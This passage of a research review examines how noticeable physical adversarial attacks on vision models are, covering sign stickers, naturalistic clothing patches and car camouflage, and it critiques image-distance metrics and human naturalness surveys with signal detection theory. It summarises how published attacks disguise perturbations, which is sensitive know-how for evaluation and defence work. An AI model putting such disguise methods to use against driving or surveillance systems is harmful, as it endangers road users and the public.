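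A complete limit might be the largest change at which no more than 5% of adults with normal vision, given unlimited viewing time, label the picture differently. Researchers testing for this limit would have to include perturbations computed from robust networks. If they had used only ordinary networks, they would have judged an L2 budget of 30 harmless, although perturbations of that size from robust networks changed nine answers in ten.

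## How conspicuous physical attacks are, and how that is measured

Someone who walks past an altered road sign has no copy of the original to compare it with, so they notice the change only if something about the sign looks odd in its surroundings. A change is imperceptible if people can't see it even when they look for it. Lamp flicker too fast for the eye to see meets this standard, and the printed perturbations at a budget of 4/255 come close. A change is inconspicuous if people see it but take it for something ordinary. The RP2 stickers are plainly visible, but a driver may take them for vandalism.

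### Why image distances fit objects badly

SSIM and LPIPS need two pictures that line up. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* that an exact reference picture is hard to get for a physical object, because conditions change between photographs. Researchers often avoid the problem by comparing digital files. *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (2024), for example, presents a physical attack but measures its stealth by the SSIM and LPIPS distances between the altered files and clean ones. These distances don't include the effects of the printer, the light and the setting on the object's appearance.

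Both measures also depend on how much of the picture has changed. *The Outline of Deception* compares a patch that follows the rim of a traffic sign with an ordinary square patch. The square is 24 pixels wide in a 128-by-128 picture, so it covers 3.5% of the area. SSIM averages over the whole picture, so even a square that has nothing in common with what it covers should score about 0.965. The square's reported score is 0.959, better than the rim patch's 0.929, although the rim patch was designed to match the sign's colours and texture.

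How conspicuous an attack is also depends on viewing distance. A person with normal sight can make out details about a sixtieth of a degree across, which is 0.3 millimetres at one metre and 9 millimetres at 30 metres. A pedestrian beside a sign can therefore see a printed texture that a distant driver can't. Whether a picture looks natural depends on where it is. A photograph of a dog is unremarkable on a T-shirt but strange on a stop sign, and measuring how much the sign differs from a clean one doesn't capture this.

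### What the attacker needs

Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers should start from what a real attacker needs. Their cases fall into three broad groups:

| The attack has to be | Example | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen, even beside the original | No convincing case found | – |
| Unsuspicious | A banned person walks past face-recognition cameras | Guards who don't know the person's face but watch for masks and odd behaviour |
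| Merely effective | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that checks the owner's face | Nobody |

The guards have never seen the banned person undisguised, so the distance between the disguised face and the real one doesn't matter. Any disguise works if it looks like a real, uncovered face. At a checkpoint where a guard compares each visitor with the matching photograph, a good prosthetic mask would be better than printed glasses because it can fool both the guard and the software.

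Gilmer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to stop signs. An attacker could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every distance and angle. Wind also knocks signs over, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

This is a strong argument against treating invisibility as a security requirement, but appearance still matters. Human drivers also notice a fallen sign, and someone will put it back up, whereas a sticker that misleads only software might stay in place for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack is also easier to deny. How much an attacker gains depends on whether passers-by report the sticker, and ratings of how natural it looks measure that only indirectly.

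### Graffiti, damage and borrowed styles

The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) lists four ways to make an attack stealthier: limiting the size of the perturbation, restricting its area, disguising it, and making it look natural. Physical attacks rely mainly on area and appearance.

A mask shaped like graffiti is a simple way to disguise an attack, but it can weaken the attack, as it did in lab tests by Eykholt and colleagues. *CNCA* (2024) measures, for whole cars, the trade-off between looking natural and fooling the detector. It generates a surface pattern from a written prompt, here "yellow black graffiti", and a threshold controls how tightly the attack is constrained. Participants rated how natural the results looked, from 1 (not natural at all) to 5. A lower average precision (AP) means the detector, YOLOv3, did worse.

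| Threshold | Detector's AP | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.606 | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.481 | 1.46 |
| None | 0.520 | 1.71 |

Relaxing the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 strengthened the attack but made the car look less natural. Relaxing it further made the car look worse without strengthening the attack, perhaps because the search becomes harder.

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) presents an attack that imitates the damage signs pick up with age. Stronger damage raised the attack's success rate but lowered the sign's structural similarity (SSIM) to the clean version.

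Style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another, lets the attacker choose the disguise. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, used it to cover signs with stains, snow or discoloration. Instead of keeping the altered picture $x'$ close to the original, they keep its style close to that of a reference picture $x^s$:

$$D_s = \sum_l \big\lVert G_l(x^s) - G_l(x') \big\rVert_2^2, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

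Here $F_{ik}$ is the value of a network's feature $i$ at position $k$, and $l$ runs over the network's layers. The matrix $G$ records which features occur together. Summing over all positions discards where they occur, so two patches of rust with spots in different places have nearly the same $G$. The full objective adds terms that preserve the object's content and keep the surface smooth, plus $\lambda$ times the attack's own loss.

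Raising $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the success rate by up to 20%, and enlarging the altered region from 40 to 120 pixels across increased it by up to 40%, but both changes make the alteration harder to hide.

Duan and colleagues showed digital pictures one at a time to 130 people, who called them "natural and realistic" 80.7% of the time for style transfer, 77.3% for PGD with a budget of 16/255, and 19.0% for an ordinary adversarial patch. They had removed all failed attacks, which left 122, 132 and 101 of the 150 pictures, respectively. They report no figure for unaltered photographs, so we can't tell how far 80.7% is below the normal rate.

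The digital result for PGD is also weak evidence of how a printed attack would perform. PGD needed a perturbation budget of 128/255 to make a classifier label printed tree bark as a street sign, and on a sports jersey it failed at every budget tested. The paper shows photographs of the style-transfer patterns succeeding in both scenes but gives no success rates for them.

### Patches drawn from an image generator

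A patch on clothing can be any picture that people might wear. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, therefore searched only among the pictures that an image generator can produce. The generator, a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on photographs, turns a list of numbers $v$ into a picture. The attack changes $v$ instead of the pixels:

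1. Choose $v$ at random and generate a picture, for example of a dog.
2. Paste it onto the people in a set of photographs and run the detector.
3. Compute the gradient of the detector's highest "person" score, back through the detector and the generator, and adjust $v$ to lower the score.
4. Clip every entry of $v$ to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, then repeat.

The generator was trained mostly on input values near zero, and it makes realistic pictures only from those. A small limit $\tau$ on these values therefore keeps the patch natural but leaves fewer patches to choose from. When ten people ranked five patches made with different limits by how natural they looked, the less natural ones were the stronger attacks.

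Hu and colleagues think that making an attack look natural inevitably weakens it somewhat. Detectors learn from huge collections of photographs to ignore most natural variation, so the patterns that disrupt them most tend to look unnatural.

Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step. In each round of the attack, the program adds noise to the patch and removes it again, guided by a written description such as "dog". This makes the patch look more like a natural picture, but without the description the patch lost its natural look.

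The next table compares these patches with the garish one by Thys and colleagues. The second column gives YOLOv2's mean average precision, scaled so that the detector scores 100 without a patch. The other columns give the percentage of "natural" votes in each group's survey, with example patches for Hu and colleagues.

| Patch | YOLOv2 score | Survey by Hu and colleagues | Survey by Lin and colleagues |
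|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 2.1–2.7 | 8.3 | 2.63 |
| GAN | 12.1 | 62.5–75.0 | 14.03 |
| Diffusion model | 11.6 | – | 69.29 |
| Random noise | 75 | – | – |
| Real picture | – | 100 | 99.99 |

The natural patches are weaker than the garish one but far stronger than noise. Adding a defence to the detector can remove their disadvantage. Lin and colleagues tested a defence that finds and removes patches. It raised YOLOv2's score against the garish patch from 2.68 to 24.53 but left the score against the diffusion patch at 11.62. They suggest that the defence had learned to recognise only noise-like patches.

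Restricting the search also makes it harder to prepare for different viewing conditions. Hu and colleagues optimised a patch for rotation, shifts, creases, blur and partial covering together. Under those conditions, the detector still scored 60.4, barely below the 63.4 it scored against a patch made without them. The generator may be unable to produce a picture that works under all of these conditions. When one of their patches was worn on a real shirt and filmed from about two metres, the detector found the wearer in 24% to 44% of cases, depending on the scene.

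The GAN patches got most of the votes in their own paper's survey but only 14% in the later survey by Lin and colleagues. The patches differed between the two surveys, and Lin and colleagues first showed participants examples of what they meant by a natural patch. A patch's share of "natural" votes depends on the survey, so it can rank patches only within the same survey.

### Edge patches on traffic signs

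A patch in the middle of a sign covers the number or symbol that drivers look at. *The Outline of Deception* instead confines the attack to a ring around the rim, 4% as wide as the picture's shorter side. The method first matches the ring's average colour to its surroundings, then its texture. It allows a LAB colour difference of up to 12, which is large enough to be clearly noticeable.

In digital tests, wider rings succeeded more often but covered more of the sign. At the chosen width, the best success rates on four classifiers were between 80% and 92%. The researchers then printed signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The success rate was close to 80% on the classifier the attack was made for, but between 43.3% and 51.7% on the other three.

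Success fell with distance, even over this short range. On a sign 75 centimetres wide that fills the picture, the ring would be 3 centimetres wide. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels would record it as 3 pixels wide at 10 metres and 0.6 pixels at 50 metres. From a distance, a thin ring is hard for a camera to record as well as for a driver to see.

The claim that people overlook the ring rests on four image measures, including SSIM, and the paper reports no test with viewers.

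### Different questions to viewers

Papers often call a physical attack natural or stealthy without testing the claim. Li and colleagues reviewed 48 physical attacks, 20 of which were described this way in their papers. Eleven of the 20 papers had no experiment to support the claim, and only five had tested it with people.

Studies that do include people measure different things. *IAP* (2025) showed 28 people with a background in machine learning an altered picture and a clean one side by side. They could mark one picture as altered, both or neither. They picked out the new patch 4.2% of the time and a standard one 94.5% of the time. This tests whether a change is imperceptible, a stricter standard than most physical attacks need to meet.

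*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) asked 121 people whether they would expect to see a given sign in daily life, which is closer to measuring suspicion. The paper attributes its good results to additions such as pandas, which make a sign look like street art.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) asked participants to choose the method whose pattern best matched its surroundings. One method will rank best in such a comparison even if every pattern is obvious.

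*Adversarial Wear and Tear* collected ratings from 32 people, and a significance test gave overwhelming evidence that naturalness differed between methods. This doesn't establish that the paper's own signs look as natural as real ones, which would require showing that any difference between them is small.

### The Physical Attack Naturalness dataset

Li and colleagues built the Physical Attack Naturalness dataset (PAN) to compare attacks under the same conditions. They used the driving simulator CARLA to render cars with five published attack patterns, with ordinary painted decoration and with no pattern. They combined these seven surfaces with two backgrounds, two light levels, eight vertical camera angles, four horizontal ones and three distances:

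$$7 \times 2 \times 2 \times 8 \times 4 \times 3 = 2{,}688 \text{ pictures}$$

Each of the 126 participants looked at 320 pictures for 2.5 seconds each, while a device tracked their gaze, and rated the naturalness of each picture from 1 to 5 after viewing it. After quality checks, every picture still had ratings from at least ten people.

Clean cars scored 3.93 on average for naturalness, and the most natural of the five attacks, MeshAdv, scored 2.77. People therefore found all five attacks much less natural than the clean cars, by more than a point. The clean cars themselves scored well below 5, perhaps because they were computer graphics.

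PAN's ranking contradicts an earlier survey in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), where 106 participants gave that paper's own car pattern a naturalness score of 60.4% and MeshAdv 43.4%. In PAN, MeshAdv did better. The style-transfer attack by Duan and colleagues, which scored 80.7% for digital pictures, was also among the five attacks that scored no higher than 2.77 on cars.

Attacks looked more natural from farther away, in brighter light and from certain angles, and changing these viewing conditions improved naturalness by up to 34.73%. The subject of the pattern mattered less. For the three attacks that imitate a chosen picture, replacing the original with a picture of a cat raised their scores by 5% to 8%.

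Conditions could also change how the attacks ranked. UPC was more natural than the style-transfer attack overall, but less natural at 10 metres. A study that shows each attack from a single viewpoint can therefore misidentify the more natural attack, even if it tests all attacks under the same conditions.

People gave lower naturalness ratings when their gaze was concentrated in one place or stayed on the vehicle. This may be because an odd pattern attracts attention, but it is only a correlation. The participants were students or other people from a university campus, with an average age of 22. They knew they were judging naturalness, so a driver with other things to watch may notice less.

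### Predicting the ratings

Collecting ratings is slow, so Li and colleagues trained a network, Dual Prior Alignment (DPA), to predict them from a single picture without a reference. DPA turns the picture into a list of features, compares the list with a learned example for each of the five ratings, and converts the similarities into probabilities $p_1$ to $p_5$. The predicted score is

$$\hat y = \sum_{\ell=1}^{5} \ell\, p_\ell$$

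If the probabilities are 5%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 20%, the prediction is 3.45. DPA is trained to match the average and spread of the ratings, and to rely on the parts of the picture that people looked at.

The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the pictures matched people's ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The researchers trained all the learned measures on PAN, then tested them on 504 real photographs without further training.

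| Measure | Simulated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS | 0.10 | −0.27 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| HyperIQA | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| DPA | 0.75 | 0.43 |

LPIPS matches people's judgements of digital distortions fairly well, but it is nearly useless for judging how natural physical attacks look, and it tends to rank real photographs of them in the opposite order from people. Li and colleagues advise against using either SSIM or LPIPS for this purpose, but they consider SSIM the better fallback.

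Most of DPA's advantage comes from the ratings it was trained on rather than its design, since an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same data reached 0.69. DPA's correlation of 0.43 on real photographs is too low for it to replace a human test. An attacker who optimised patterns against DPA might also find some that it rates highly and people don't, as happened with other learned measures.

### Counting false alarms

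*SCOOTER*, a larger and more recent benchmark, covers digital pictures, but its design would also suit photographs of objects. Its 346 participants rated both altered and unaltered pictures, after passing tests of colour vision and comprehension of the task. An attack counts as imperceptible only if the average rating of its pictures is within 0.2 of the average for unaltered pictures. None of the six attacks tested met this standard, including three that change colours and three that use diffusion models.

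The unaltered pictures are essential because people also find fault with normal objects. Suppose a study reports that observers flagged 60% of altered road signs as suspicious. This sounds like a conspicuous attack, but the same observers may have flagged 50% of the clean signs too. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

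$H$ is the share of altered signs that observers flag, $F$ is the share of clean signs that they flag, and $z(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. The model assumes that how odd a sign seems varies from one viewing to the next, and that observers flag a sign when its oddness passes their personal threshold. The value $d'$ is the average difference in oddness between altered and clean signs, in standard deviations. A suspicious observer flags more signs of both kinds, but that alone doesn't change $d'$.

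| Altered signs flagged | Clean signs flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 5% | 1.90 |

In the middle row, $z(0.6)$ is 0.253 and $z(0.5)$ is 0, so $d'$ is about 0.25. Someone with this sensitivity who saw an altered and a clean sign side by side would pick the altered one about 57% of the time, compared with about 91% for someone with a $d'$ of 1.90. Reporting only that "60% noticed" the attack would not distinguish between any of the rows.

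The style-transfer result is also hard to interpret without a rejection rate for clean photographs. People rejected 19.3% of the style-transfer pictures as unnatural. If they would also have rejected 15% of clean photographs, $d'$ is 0.17 and the alteration is very hard to spot. If they would have rejected only 2%, $d'$ is 1.19 and the alteration is fairly easy to spot.

The estimate also needs enough judgements to be precise. With 100 independent judgements of altered signs and 100 of clean ones, the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.25 runs from about −0.10 to 0.60, which includes both nearly undetectable and moderately noticeable attacks. With 1,000 of each, the interval narrows to between 0.14 and 0.36. Repeated judgements from the same few people add less precision because they aren't independent.

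For stickers on a sign, researchers would also need to compare the adversarial stickers with ordinary ones of the same size in the same places. If observers flag both kinds equally often, the adversarial pattern is no more suspicious than common vandalism, even if both are easy to tell from a clean sign.
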